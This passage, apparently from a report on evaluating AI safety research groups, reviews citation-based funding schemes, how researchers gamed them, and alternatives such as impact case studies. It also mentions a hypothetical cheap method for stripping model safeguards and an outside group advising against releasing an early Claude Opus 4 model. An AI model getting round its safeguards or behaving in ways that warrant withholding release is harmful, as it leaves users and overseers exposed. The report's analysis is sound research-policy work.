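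REF 2029 also says that all four main panels have agreed on shared criteria and definitions of quality for the first time. Past panels seem to have differed in strictness. In 2014, clinical medicine had 0.58 four-star papers for every highly cited paper, while mathematics had 1.20. No single citation threshold could have matched the four-star ("world-leading") grade in both subjects, and anyone who tried to set one threshold for both alignment theory and model testing would face the same problem.

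### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have also begun to test whether language models can grade papers. In 2024, Thelwall graded 51 of their own articles by the REF's criteria and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, do the same. Individual sets of the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with Thelwall's grades, but averaging 15 sets of scores raised the correlation to 0.51. Averaging repeated judgements removed some of the noise, as it does with human readers.

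Thelwall and Yaghi then tested a smaller model on up to 200 articles from each of the 34 subject areas in REF 2021. They gave it only titles and abstracts, and compared its score for each article with the average grade of the department that submitted it, since grades for single papers are not public. The correlation was 0.78 in psychology and 0.08 in philosophy. In clinical medicine it was −0.12, although this is one of the subjects where citations match panel grades most closely. If the model and citations make such different mistakes, combining them might work better than either alone.

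Language models are attractive for safety groups because they can score a technical report on the day it appears, without a database or years of citations. If a group runs the model on its own computers, it also doesn't have to send confidential reports to an outside company. In 2025, Thelwall tested Gemma 3, a model small enough to download, on 104,187 articles. Its scores correlated positively with department grades in all 34 subject areas, and the correlations were about 84% as strong as those of a leading model from the year before.

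However, a model given only an abstract is grading what the paper claims, and a careless study can have a confident abstract. Today's models are far stronger and can read the whole paper, so the early results may understate what they can do. But models have mostly been tested in ways that reward recognising the kind of work strong departments produce, and a small safety group may do good work of a kind that few departments do.

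The UK's REF 2029 allows AI only for internal administration and leaves judgements of quality to people, Roberts reports. Catriona Firth of Research England said in December 2026 that, given the money at stake, the REF is "not the place to experiment" with AI tools (*REF 'not the place' to experiment with AI assessment*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Firth added that even the exercise after 2029 would not adopt anything radically different before Research England had tested it.

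That exercise may still change a good deal. Salmon (2026) reports in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* that Christopher Smith, Research England's incoming executive chair, called thinking about future evaluation a "critical priority" but said it would be a disaster if this undermined REF 2029.

A foundation that funds safety research has much less money at stake than the REF and can experiment more cheaply. If it has kept reviewers' grades from past grant rounds, it could have a model score the same applications and check how often its scores agree with the grades before using them in a decision.

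## What researchers do when the numbers bring rewards

An indicator describes a group's work most reliably when nobody has a reason to raise it. Once money or jobs depend on the number, researchers put more effort into whatever it counts. A funder may want this if researchers respond by doing more good research, but there are usually easier ways to raise the number.

Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, start from the "rational cheaters" model, in which employees game a rule when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They expect the response to depend on the size of the reward, the effort that gaming takes, the risk of getting caught, the penalty for it, and the scientists' own ethics. But much of the response need not involve cheating. For example, a researcher with time for either a paper or a software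 tool can choose the paper because it counts in the evaluation, without breaking any rule.

*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) lists three main effects described in the literature. In goal displacement, a high score becomes an aim in itself. In risk avoidance, researchers stay away from unusual or interdisciplinary topics that may score badly. In task reduction, they neglect work that earns no credit, such as teaching. Until recently, most of the evidence for these effects was anecdotal.

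Better evidence is hard to get, because a country usually changes its rules once, often while research budgets and databases are growing too. A convincing study has to show that behaviour changed after the rule did, that the two are connected, and that nothing else explains the change. Researchers can also see a new rule coming and change their behaviour before it takes effect. The clearest cases involve odd behaviour that is difficult to explain any other way. For example, under the Czech evaluation system, the number of books that met the minimum criteria for credit rose sharply, and universities and departments were publishing their own academics' books.

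### Australia paid for papers

In the mid-1990s, the Australian government began to distribute some research money by a formula that included research students, research income and publications. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) explains that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. Between 1995 and 2000, each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*.

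The formula paid the same for a weak paper as for a strong one. Butler found that output rose dramatically, with the biggest increase in journals at the lower end of the impact scale. In a companion paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler reported that Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index grew by 25% in a decade. Over part of the same period, Australia's rank for citation impact among 11 OECD countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler also compared universities with hospitals and government laboratories, whose publications followed a different pattern.

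The fall from sixth place to tenth happened before the government introduced the formula, so the formula cannot have caused it, although people cited the fall for years as proof that paying for papers produces worse papers. Butler blamed a broader cause, a growing culture of evaluation, and two universities that Butler studied in detail had already adopted new research management strategies in the late 1980s. This broader explanation is more plausible but harder to test, because a culture has no specific starting date.

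Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's main conclusion. They found that Australia increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research after it introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also had trouble finding the decline in a reconstruction of Butler's data. They concluded that if the funding affected quality at all, the effect was positive.

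Several bibliometricians replied in the same journal. Some pointed out that van den Besselaar and colleagues had the same problem as Butler, because a change that follows a policy may have other causes. They argued that nobody could say from the available evidence whether the formula had raised or lowered quality. This seems right. Both sides agree that Australian researchers published more, but they disagree about whether average quality fell, and neither has shown what the formula contributed.

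A narrower lesson for funders from the case is that a group's average quality can fall as its output grows, even if it produces as much good work as before. Suppose a group has ten papers with a mean normalized citation score of 1.4, and a new reward for volume leads it to publish five more that average 0.5. Its mean falls to (14 + 2.5) / 15 = 1.1, although it still has the ten good papers and its total score has risen from 14 to 16.5. Whether this is a loss depends on what the staff would otherwise have done with the time they spent on the extra papers.

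### Italy set thresholds for careers

Italy applied its indicators to individual academics. Since a 2010 reform, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor has first needed a national accreditation, the ASN. In the sciences, it uses three indicators: journal articles, citations and the h-index. When the system began, candidates generally had to beat the median of professors already at the rank they sought on at least two of the three before a committee would consider them. Committee members also had to pass thresholds.

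The citation indicators included self-citations, so a researcher who was a few citations short could make up the difference by citing their own earlier work in their next paper.

Baccini and colleagues looked for the effect in national data. They defined a country's inwardness as

*I* = 100 × *S* / *C*,

where *C* is the number of citations to the country's papers from a given year and *S* is the number of those that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. If Italian papers from one year have 1,000 citations and 250 of them come from papers with an Italian author, inwardness is 25%. This measure picks up ordinary self-citation as well as citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another. A well-run club is invisible in its members' individual self-citation rates.

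A country can have high inwardness for innocent reasons. Large countries have more domestic papers to cite, and international collaboration also raises inwardness, because a joint French and Italian paper counts as domestic when either country cites it. The study therefore compared the G10 group of rich countries from 2000 to 2016, looking for a sudden change in one country relative to the others. Inwardness rose slowly everywhere, and the countries' order stayed stable except that Italy climbed from 20.6% in 2000 to the highest level in the group. Italy also had the lowest rate of international collaboration, so collaboration is an unlikely explanation for its rise. The study concluded that the most likely explanation was widespread strategic citation.

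A later study, *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, again found that Italy was the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, which began in 2010. The rules took effect over the next two years, but the timing fits if the indicators are organised by the year of the cited paper, as inwardness is, because papers from 2010 collect most of their citations later.

National figures cannot show who changed their behaviour. Abramo and colleagues followed more than 15,000 Italian professors and controlled for how many earlier papers each could cite, how many co-authors they had and how specialised they were. Self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5% after the accreditation began. The rise appeared in every discipline and rank, with very few extreme cases, and its size depended on how much a professor stood to gain from accreditation. Seeber and colleagues had already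 studied four research areas and found a significant increase in self-citation among scientists who still needed to meet the thresholds.

This is stronger evidence than Australia's because the response varied with each person's incentive, which a general trend would not easily explain. It still does not show how much of the increase was improper. Abramo and colleagues point out that some authors may have become more careful about crediting their own earlier work once they knew citations mattered.

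Other critics deny that there was a surge. *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019), a reply to Baccini and colleagues, credits bibliometric evaluation with raising the impact of Italian research. It draws on a database of the world's 100,000 most cited scientists, which is poorly suited to detecting this kind of gaming because scientists cited that widely could pass the Italian thresholds without citing themselves.

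Self-citation rates also depend on how self-citation is defined. A narrow definition counts only an author's citations of their own papers, while a broader one counts any citation between papers that share an author. Abramo and colleagues report a rate of 11% for Norwegian scientists under the narrow definition and 21% under the broader one. For one Italian researcher who almost always published with a much more prolific colleague, a public database gave a self-citation rate of 92%, while a manual check of the researcher's own citations gave less than 25%. Members of a small safety group often write together, so the broader definition could make most of them look like heavy self-citers because of one person's habits.

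Excluding self-citations from the count helps, but it does not remove the reward, because self-citations also seem to attract citations from other people. Fowler and Aksnes estimated in a 2007 study that each additional self-citation brings about one extra citation from others after one year and about three after five years, apparently because it makes the earlier paper more visible. Part of this increase may instead reflect other differences between researchers who self-cite a lot and those who don't.

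Italian researchers also had a reason to add authors, because under full counting an extra name does not reduce the others' credit. In a polemical 2018 talk, *Performance-based incentives, research evaluation systems and the trickle-down of bad science*, Baccini quotes a member of Italy's evaluation agency who described a department head writing to colleagues to make sure that inactive staff became co-authors. The practice does not seem to be limited to Italy, since Baccini also cites a survey in which about 30% of economists and just over 40% of medical researchers reported honorary authors on their papers.

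### Norway paid more for better journals

Norway designed its indicator to avoid what people then believed had happened in Australia. A committee sorted journals and publishers into two levels. Level 2 held the leading ones in each subject and could cover at most a fifth of the subject's publications. A journal article earned one point at level 1 and three at level 2. Its authors shared the points, so each of four authors on a level 1 article earned 0.25 points for their institution.

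Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, examined the results with citation data, interviews and surveys of researchers and managers. Publication points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012, and articles in Web of Science by 69%. Some of this growth had other causes, since the increase in Web of Science articles began before the indicator did and research funding also grew a lot. But publication points grew much faster than resources, and the evaluators thought the indicator had probably contributed.

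They found almost none of the feared side effects. Citation impact stayed flat, neither falling as Butler described nor improving as Norway had hoped. They saw no sign that researchers were splitting their work into more and thinner papers ("salami publishing"), and no harm to collaboration. Individual cases surely existed, but too few to show up in the national figures.

The response came mostly from people who had published little before. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a year almost tripled, while research staff grew by about a fifth. Those who did publish averaged 20% more level 1 publications and 10% more level 2 publications than before. Institutions with a weak tradition of academic publishing changed most, and some money moved from the large universities to smaller institutions.

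All this happened even though the indicator distributed only about 2% of the sector's funds. One reason is that universities also used it to judge individual researchers, which its designers had warned against. Many departments set targets for each researcher, published comparisons or rewarded people for their points. The evaluators thought the system's simplicity, one of its main attractions, made this almost impossible to prevent. A foundation that publishes a score for each safety group should expect the groups' managers to calculate one for each employee.

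Researchers still disagree about whether the two levels protected quality. Jesper Schneider, one of the evaluators, and his colleagues later argued that Norway had avoided a rise in low-impact papers because its points took quality into account. Critics replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the evidence in Schneider's article contradicted its conclusion. Schneider and his colleagues then said they had not meant to make a causal claim.

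Norway removed the points from university budgets in 2025 but kept them for hospitals and research institutes, so the committee still has to rank journals. Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget's *Referat fra møte 12. september 2025* (2025) reports that the committee was planning to add OpenAlex to its data because Scopus covers 95.5% of the listed journals in rheumatology but only 16.4% of those in Nordic studies. The change will eventually show what happens when the reward disappears. Preliminary figures from the University of Bergen (2025) showed 3% fewer publications for 2024, though 2% more at level 2, but one university's figures for one year are not enough to draw a conclusion.

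### Which countries have dropped or changed their systems

Denmark copied much of the Norwegian model, but parliament froze the Danish indicator in December 2021, officially because it cost too much to administer. In Dalland's *Fastfrosset indikator* (2023), Schneider, who had advised the Danish ministry on the design, doubts that cost was the only reason and suspects that opponents of the indicator had persuaded politicians to drop it. He says such indicators tend to produce a shock at first and then lose their effect as people learn to target them. Deutz and colleagues found that Danish researchers had adapted differently by field before the freeze. Natural scientists appeared to concentrate on high-impact journals that earned more points, while social scientists wrote more journal articles and humanities scholars contributed more to edited collections.

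Abolishing a national research indicator does not necessarily stop universities from using one. In *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University*, Bennike and Melchiorsen (2022) describe how the Danish university set up a committee to design a replacement indicator for its own budgeting within a year.

Australia no longer counts publications in its block-grant formula. In 2011 the government also dropped journal rankings from ERA, its national assessment system, after it saw universities using them in ways that could discourage research of mainly local value. The end of ERA itself had more to do with workload. The review that recommended ending it compared it to using "a Ferrari to pop down the shops for milk and bread", as Future Campus reports in *Everyone Gets A Ribbon*. The review also firmly opposed replacing ERA with a light exercise based on metrics, according to *End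 of an ERA, but ARC still working on what is next*.

New Zealand had the same complaint about workload but chose to use a citation measure. In 2024 it cancelled its next assessment round, and from 2029 a new fund will distribute NZ$315 million a year. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Tertiary Research Excellence Fund* page, 30% of this, or about NZ$95 million, will depend on a field-weighted citation measure for universities. The minister said the fund would cut compliance costs and end the "burdensome" preparation of a portfolio for each researcher, according to the New Zealand National Party's *Tertiary Research Excellence Fund focused on driving economic growth* (2026). The Tertiary Education Union, in *Hau Taki Haere Tertiary Update No 10, 2026*, expects the citation measure to favour established disciplines.

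China had some of the strongest incentives, since many universities paid researchers cash for papers in leading journals. Baccini links these payments to fraud. In April 2017 the journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 107 papers because of faked peer reviews, and a Chinese government investigation found 486 authors guilty of misconduct to varying degrees. In 2020, China's education and science ministries said that institutions relied too heavily on counts of indexed papers. They told universities to stop using these counts as a direct measure of quality and to stop paying for papers.

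China moved away from national indicators, and Australia dropped journal rankings, largely because they distorted incentives. Elsewhere the official reason was usually the cost of the assessment exercise. The retreat from national indicators is therefore weaker evidence of gaming than it first appears. Concern about cost can also bring citations back, as it did with New Zealand's new fund.

### Machine-written papers and bought citations

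All of these systems date from a time when writing a paper took weeks or months. Language models have made it much faster. In 2025, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially changed about 22% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. Most of this was probably help with wording. But in the same year, a paper produced entirely by an AI system from Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR. By October 2025, arXiv was receiving so many computer science survey and position papers, many of them machine-written, that it stopped accepting any that had not already passed peer review.

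A machine-written paper can be sound, but such papers have made paper counts a weaker measure of how much work a group did. If two groups of eight had the same ideas, one could publish six papers and the other thirty, mostly because it was more willing to let a model write up minor results.

More papers also mean more citations. If the extra citations are spread evenly, field normalization corrects for them, because the field's average rises too. But they may not be spread evenly. Algaba and colleagues used a language model to suggest references for recent machine-learning papers and found that its suggestions were skewed towards highly cited work even more strongly than human authors' choices are. If authors accept such suggestions, famous papers will pull further ahead in citations, and a small group working on an unusual safety topic will fall behind even if its work hasn't changed.

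Invented references have attracted more attention but probably distort citation counts less. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported finding about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. A reference to a paper that does not exist gives nobody a citation, unless a database matches it to a real paper with a similar title. But invented references suggest that some authors have not read what they cite, which makes their real references weaker evidence of influence too.

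Bought citations are a more direct threat because they weaken the argument that citations are hard to fake. In a study published in 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues created a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations for $300, and the citations appeared on Google Scholar. Selective databases are harder to manipulate, but they miss most of a safety group's reports and preprints. An evaluator who wants good coverage therefore has to accept more risk of manipulation and, for a group with a dozen papers, should check who is citing those papers.

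Traded citations are the hardest to detect. Baccini and colleagues note that even when an analyst can see heavy citation within a group of scholars, the data do not show which citations were favours. Safety researchers who work on the same narrow problem will naturally cite one another a lot.

### How safety groups might respond

Nobody has yet tied a large share of AI safety funding to a published bibliometric score, so what follows about safety groups is prediction. The evidence from national systems is much better for some of researchers' responses than for others.

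| Response | Evidence from national systems |
|---|---|
| Citing one's own work more | Good, from individual data in Italy |
| Publishing more | Good that output rose in Australia and Norway, less certain why |
| Adding authors who did little | Surveys and anecdotes |
| Splitting work into more papers | Widely suspected, but no sign in Norway's national figures |
| Choosing safer topics, or neglecting work that does not count | Mostly researchers' own accounts |
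| Publishing dangerous results | No close equivalent |

The incentive could be far stronger for a safety group than it was for a university. If four extra papers raised a group's chance of renewing a $1 million grant from 50% to 60%, the expected gain would be $100,000, or $25,000 per paper. That is more than twenty times what an Australian university earned per paper in the 1990s, though prices have risen since. But a small group's funder often knows its staff personally and would be more likely than a ministry to notice padding.

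The easiest way for researchers to respond to these rewards is to split their work into more papers. Suppose a group could publish three related experiments as one paper with 60 citations or as three papers with 25 each. Splitting would triple the group's paper count and raise its total citations to 75, but cut its citations per paper from 60 to 25. A funder can therefore discourage splitting by using citations per paper.

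When funders use averages, groups are tempted instead to leave weak papers unpublished. Group A in the worked comparison had 12 papers with a mean normalized score of 1.42. Without the four lowest-scoring papers, its mean would have been 16.4 / 8 = 2.05. Those four might include a failed replication or a method that didn't work, which other safety researchers would want to know about. A funder who asks for a fixed number of works, as the REF does, avoids most of this problem, because a group gains nothing by publishing extra papers and isn't penalized for weak ones.

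Small numbers also make thresholds easy to cross. Three citations were enough to move one of Group A's papers into or out of the top 10%, and two could raise the h-index of the twelve-paper group in the earlier example from 7 to 8. A group could supply these citations itself by citing the older paper in its next two or three papers, without anyone feeling they had cheated.

A slower and probably more harmful response is to drift towards mainstream machine learning. A group that works on AI control, for example, could move towards making models more reliable in general, where thousands of researchers might cite it, and still call the work safety. No single paper would look like gaming. The funder might see the group's scores rise and conclude that it was improving, when it had stopped doing the work that made it worth funding.

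Norway's indicator had the largest effect on people and institutions that had published little, which suggests that a similar one would most affect the many engineers and model testers in safety groups who have published little. Norway's indicator also gave no points for reports, and many researchers asked for a lower level that would reward some reports. Under a similar rule, a safety group that tests models would have reason to spend six weeks turning a finished test report into a conference paper instead of testing the next model. It would also have reason to spend less time advising governments, maintaining software and privately warning developers.

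The most serious prediction is that rewarding citations would encourage groups to publish results they ought to keep private. Suppose a team finds a cheap way to strip the safeguards from widely used models. It would get no citations for telling only the developers, but if it published the full method, dozens of papers might test and cite it. The group would get the credit, while any harm would fall on other people. There is no documented case of a safety group publishing a dangerous result to improve its citation record, and most researchers in the field would probably be appalled by the idea. But borderline cases are common, and rewarding citations would favour publication in each of them. It would also penalise groups with non-disclosure policies like MIRI's.

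### The case for some pressure to publish

Safety groups can also publish too little. A group that shares its results only on a forum whose readers have the same funders and assumptions may go years without hearing a basic objection. Submitting to a machine-learning conference is one of the better ways to find out whether the work is weak, because to get a paper accepted the group has to describe its methods, compare them with alternatives and answer reviewers who do not already agree that the problem matters.

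Norway offers some support for this view. Its indicator probably drew many inactive researchers into publishing, and average impact did not fall. Van den Besselaar and colleagues argue that Australian research improved under a cruder system. Both cases are evidence against the idea that rewarding publication must fill journals with poor papers, though neither shows that outside criticism improved anyone's research.

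A funder could check for insularity by adapting the Italian measure. If 180 of a group's 240 citations come from authors at safety organisations, its inwardness is 75%. As with countries, the level alone is weak evidence of insularity, since a specialised group naturally has specialised readers. A steep rise over several years would be a reason to ask whether anyone outside the field still finds the work useful, although growth in the safety field would also raise the figure.

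The value of outside criticism is a reason for groups to submit important work to people who may disagree with it, but not a reason to reward a group's tenth paper as much as its first. A funder could ask each group to submit one major result a year for external review, either at a conference or by paid critics, and read the reviews whether or not the paper is accepted. Further papers would earn nothing extra, so the group would have little reason to split its results across several papers or chase a popular topic. Groups could send sensitive work to reviewers in confidence.

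## Judging a safety group against its own aims

A funder who doesn't want to reward papers and citations still has to choose between groups. Most guides to responsible research evaluation recommend much the same procedure. The evaluator finds out what the group is trying to do, chooses evidence that fits those aims, has experts read some of the work, uses indicators to check the experts' judgement, and lets the group correct mistakes in the data. The guides were written for universities, but most of their advice suits safety groups too.

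### From purpose to evidence

*The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) sets out ten principles for using research indicators. One is that evaluators should measure a group against its own mission, state the goals at the start and choose indicators that clearly relate to them. Similarly, the first stage of SCOPE, a five-stage method for planning an evaluation, is "Start with what you value". An international network of research managers developed SCOPE, and the UK's funding bodies have used it in planning a new national assessment system, according to INORMS's *SCOPE Framework for Research Evaluation*.

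An evaluator who opens a citation database before deciding what to value will probably end up valuing whatever is in it. Suppose a group tests new AI models so that developers learn about dangerous behaviour before release. A funder could ask how many tests the group finished in time, whether developers changed anything as a result, and whether another team could repeat the tests. A funder can't learn any of this from citation counts. Judging a theory group would require different evidence, such as whether other theorists have used its definitions or found flaws in its proofs.

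The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers began in December 2012, also aims to widen the choice of evidence. Its main target is the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. Signatories agree not to use it as a substitute for judging individual papers, or in decisions about jobs and grants. Funders who sign also agree to state their criteria openly and to consider datasets, software and influence on policy and practice. DORA counts trained young scientists among the outputs of research, so a fellowship programme could claim credit for its fellows as well as their papers. But it doesn't rule out citation counts for individual papers, so a funder could sign it and still use most of the indicators described earlier.

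Experts then read a selection of the work. *Harnessing the Metric Tide* (Gadd, Wilsdon and Curry, 2022) advised against using metrics alone in the UK's REF. A safety group will naturally submit its best work. To see how typical that work is, a funder could ask for four pieces and draw two more at random from the group's full list.

Hicks and colleagues recommend reporting no more than one decimal place and using several indicators, because relying on a single one encourages gaming. They also want evaluators to set the rules for collecting data before the research is complete. This matters because the choice of counting rule could determine which group came out ahead in the earlier worked comparison.

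Finally, the group checks the data. Hicks and colleagues think everyone in a bibliometric study should be able to confirm that the evaluator has identified their work correctly, and they tell evaluators to budget for this. For a group of eight, it may take one email with a list of works attached. Gadd and colleagues go further and want the people being evaluated to help design the indicators and interpret the results. This would help a funder who doesn't know what a good year looks like for a theory group. But the group could then pick measures on which it already does well, so the funder and the group should agree on the measures when the grant starts rather than at renewal.

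Some of the advice works badly for small groups. Gadd and colleagues want evaluations to include "data for good", such as gender pay gaps and surveys of staff about their leaders. In a group of eight, one new hire could reverse the pay gap, and a manager could probably guess who wrote each survey response.

### Impact case studies

The UK's REF has the most developed method for judging what research achieves outside universities. REF 2029 (2025) defines impact as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia, and explicitly includes preventing harm and reducing risk. This seems close to a safety group's purpose. But under this definition, a group would get credit if a company used its test when deciding whether to release a model, but not if other researchers built on its theory.

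A case study is a narrative of at most 2,200 words, with up to six references to the research and up to ten sources that corroborate the claims. The sources have to come from outside the university and can be public reports, confidential documents or statements from people who used the research. Panels judge the case from the narrative, and the REF team audits the sources for only some cases.

The university has to show that its research made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that the impact would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without it. If the panel disagrees, the case gets no stars. Suppose a safety group reports a flaw to a developer, which fixes it two weeks later. The dates are easy to establish, but it is much harder to find out whether the developer's own staff would soon have noticed the flaw. The best source is probably someone at the company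 who has no reason to flatter the group.

The REF's rules exclude anticipated benefits. An impact must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028, although the research behind it can date from as early as 2008. A group that prepares for AI systems that don't exist yet may therefore have nothing to submit, and a group founded in 2024 has had little time for its research to be useful. A funder who copies the REF's method should leave room for work whose value depends on future events, even though claims about future benefits are much harder to check.

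Universities also choose their strongest cases, so an institution with one success and nine failures can look the same as one with ten successes. This favours large organisations unless they have to submit more cases. Suppose each researcher runs one project with a 10% chance of producing an impressive case. A group of eight then has a 57% chance of having at least one, while a lab of 30 has a 96% chance. The REF requires three cases from a unit of 30 but only one from a unit of eight. The lab has a 59% chance of having at least three, so this rule almost removes its advantage.

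The method is expensive. Universities spent £141 million preparing impact statements for REF 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities spent average £3 million each on 2021 REF*. Technopolis, the consultancy that estimated the costs, counted 6,781 case studies, so each cost about £21,000. For the exercise as a whole, small institutions spent £14,000 per researcher and large ones spent £4,000. At £14,000 per researcher, a group of eight would spend £112,000 on a full submission. A safety funder could probably learn most of what it needs from a two-page account and a call to the people who used the work.

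Case studies and citations are partly related. According to UKRI's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies*, most of the research behind the cases had more citations than the world average. However, REF 2021 accepted a case only if the research behind it was of at least two-star quality, which excluded some research that was useful but academically weak. REF 2029 has dropped this requirement because research below that standard can also have excellent impact.

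### The Dutch protocol

Dutch universities judge a group by its own aims throughout the evaluation. The country's universities and national institutes have to assess all their research every six years under the *Strategy Evaluation Protocol* (2020), published by the association of universities (VSNU), the national research funder (NWO) and the academy of sciences (KNAW). KNAW's *Manual for research assessments SEP 2021-2027* (2023) describes the main goal as evaluating each unit in light of its own aims and strategy.

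According to the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), the unit writes a self-evaluation, and a committee of independent experts reads it, visits the unit and gives a judgement. The committee can use quantitative indicators if it finds them helpful. It considers research quality, societal relevance and viability, which is roughly whether the unit can carry out its plans in the years ahead. It also looks at matters such as open science and doctoral training.

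Under the Strategy Evaluation Protocol, the unit proposes its own indicators of quality and explains what they indicate. The protocol contains no list of indicators and no benchmarks, according to Leiden Madtrics' *Research evaluation in context 2*. Instead, the unit has to make a "coherent narrative argument supported by factual evidence", as the protocol is quoted in *Research evaluations following the Strategy Evaluation Protocol* (2024). Evaluators also stopped using the journal impact factor in 2021, according to Research Professional News' *Revised evaluation protocol puts emphasis on quality of individual publications*.

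A safety group could use this approach with few changes. Viability is especially relevant because a small group's earlier papers can keep being cited for years after key people have left. The University of Groningen's *Groningen Research Assessment Protocol* (2024) notes that the current version puts less weight on past performance than earlier versions, which also helps new groups.

But a donor will find the results hard to use when choosing between two groups. If a safety group reports on tests it ran for developers and a university lab reports on doctoral training, both can succeed on their own terms, but the donor has no common scale for comparing them. A group can also succeed by setting itself an easy target or one that doesn't matter. Indicators of progress towards an aim can't show whether the aim deserves money, so the donor has to decide that separately.

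Committees don't always manage to judge units on their own merits either. Leiden Madtrics' *Research evaluation in context 4* calls this "easier said than done" and warns that evaluations may depart from the protocol. Reviewers who have spent their careers comparing publication lists may go back to doing so when they face an unfamiliar kind of group.

### AI Safety Camp and MATS

Some safety organisations have tried to measure something closer to their aims. AI Safety Camp, which runs short team projects for newcomers, commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, thought that such a short programme contributed mainly by bringing in people who would not otherwise have joined the field, so they tried to count new researchers.

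Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting work from the camp itself. Excluding people with previous research experience in related fields left 8, or 7.9% of the 101. They also surveyed participants from all the camps. Only 24 of 249 replied, and 4 of those called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate was 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin trusted the first method more and settled on a rate of 5% to 10%.

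The cost per new researcher is

cost = annual budget / (participants per year × share who become new researchers).

With 100 participants and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the estimate ranges from $6,000 to $60,000. Holton and Yagudin report a middle range of $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, they estimated that the philanthropic Long-Term Future Fund spent about $53,000 a year on each person it paid to learn new skills and about $80,000 on each researcher it supported.

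The sample was small, so the standard 95% interval for 8 people out of 101 is wide, from about 4% to 15%. At the larger budget, that means between $20,000 and $73,000 per researcher. A bigger problem is that people who apply to a safety programme are already interested in safety, so some of the eight would presumably have become safety researchers without it, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, and a more selective programme like MATS has many such applicants.

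Their measure is also partly bibliometric, since they counted a participant as a "new researcher" only if that person published. Someone who took an engineering job on a company's safety team and never published would not count. Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, which they considered too difficult.

MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes in early and mid-2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, so 78% is probably too high.

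The survey also asked what would have happened without the programme. 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, but this figure combines people who had a slight doubt with people who were fairly sure. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better. These answers are guesses, and many respondents felt grateful to the programme. MATS also asked about negative effects and published some of the answers, including one from a person who came away feeling out of place in the field.

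Jobs can be hard to classify even when everyone replies. MATS listed three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, and two of them described jobs at Anthropic that involved pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. A funder might count this as a success if they think safety-minded staff make such companies more careful, or as harm if they think the companies are moving too fast.

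Several programmes can also claim the same result. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Holton and Yagudin report that AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both claims may be true, since a founder might have needed both programmes, but a funder that adds up its grantees' achievements would count Apollo twice.

### How funders choose

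The large safety funders rely mainly on judgement. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants began with a description of at most 300 words, which took far less time than a REF submission. By listing the areas, Open Philanthropy judged groups partly against its own aims. This is reasonable for a donor with a view about what matters, but a group with an unusual agenda may look weak only because it doesn't fit the list.

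The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, asks several reviewers to study the applications separately. Each estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each organisation, and an algorithm uses these estimates to suggest grants. The process is designed to favour groups that at least one reviewer is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. If three reviewers give group A scores of 9, 2 and 2, and group B scores of 5, 5 and 5, a funder who went by the average would choose B, but the fund's method may well choose A. This protects unusual work, but one reviewer's enthusiasm for a friend's project can also be enough to get it funded.

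Neither process gives citations a formal role. Both funders publish their grants but usually say little about why they chose one group over another, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the reviewers judged well.

### Evidence other than citations

Funders and donors can look for several signs that a group's work has been useful. Each of them needs some checking.

| Evidence | How to verify it | How it can mislead |
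|---|---|---|
| A developer adopts the group's test | Read the developer's safety reports and ask its staff what they changed | The developer may run the test too late to matter, or prefer a test its models pass |
| Other teams reuse a method | Look for it in their code and ask a few of them how they use it | Automated downloads inflate the numbers, and some users may be making AI more capable rather than safer |
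| The group finds errors in other people's claims | Look for a correction by the original researchers or an independent replication | Small errors are easy to find, and perhaps nobody relied on the claim |
| A government uses the work | Search policy documents and ask the officials who drafted them | Officials may cite research to support a decision they have already made |
| People trained by the group work in safety | Check what they are doing a few years later | Many might have entered the field anyway |

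Adoption by developers is probably the most direct evidence for a group that tests models. Developers often publish a "system card" with a new model, which describes its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model. This is stronger evidence than a statement that an outside group ran some tests, because it shows that the group found something unwelcome to the developer.

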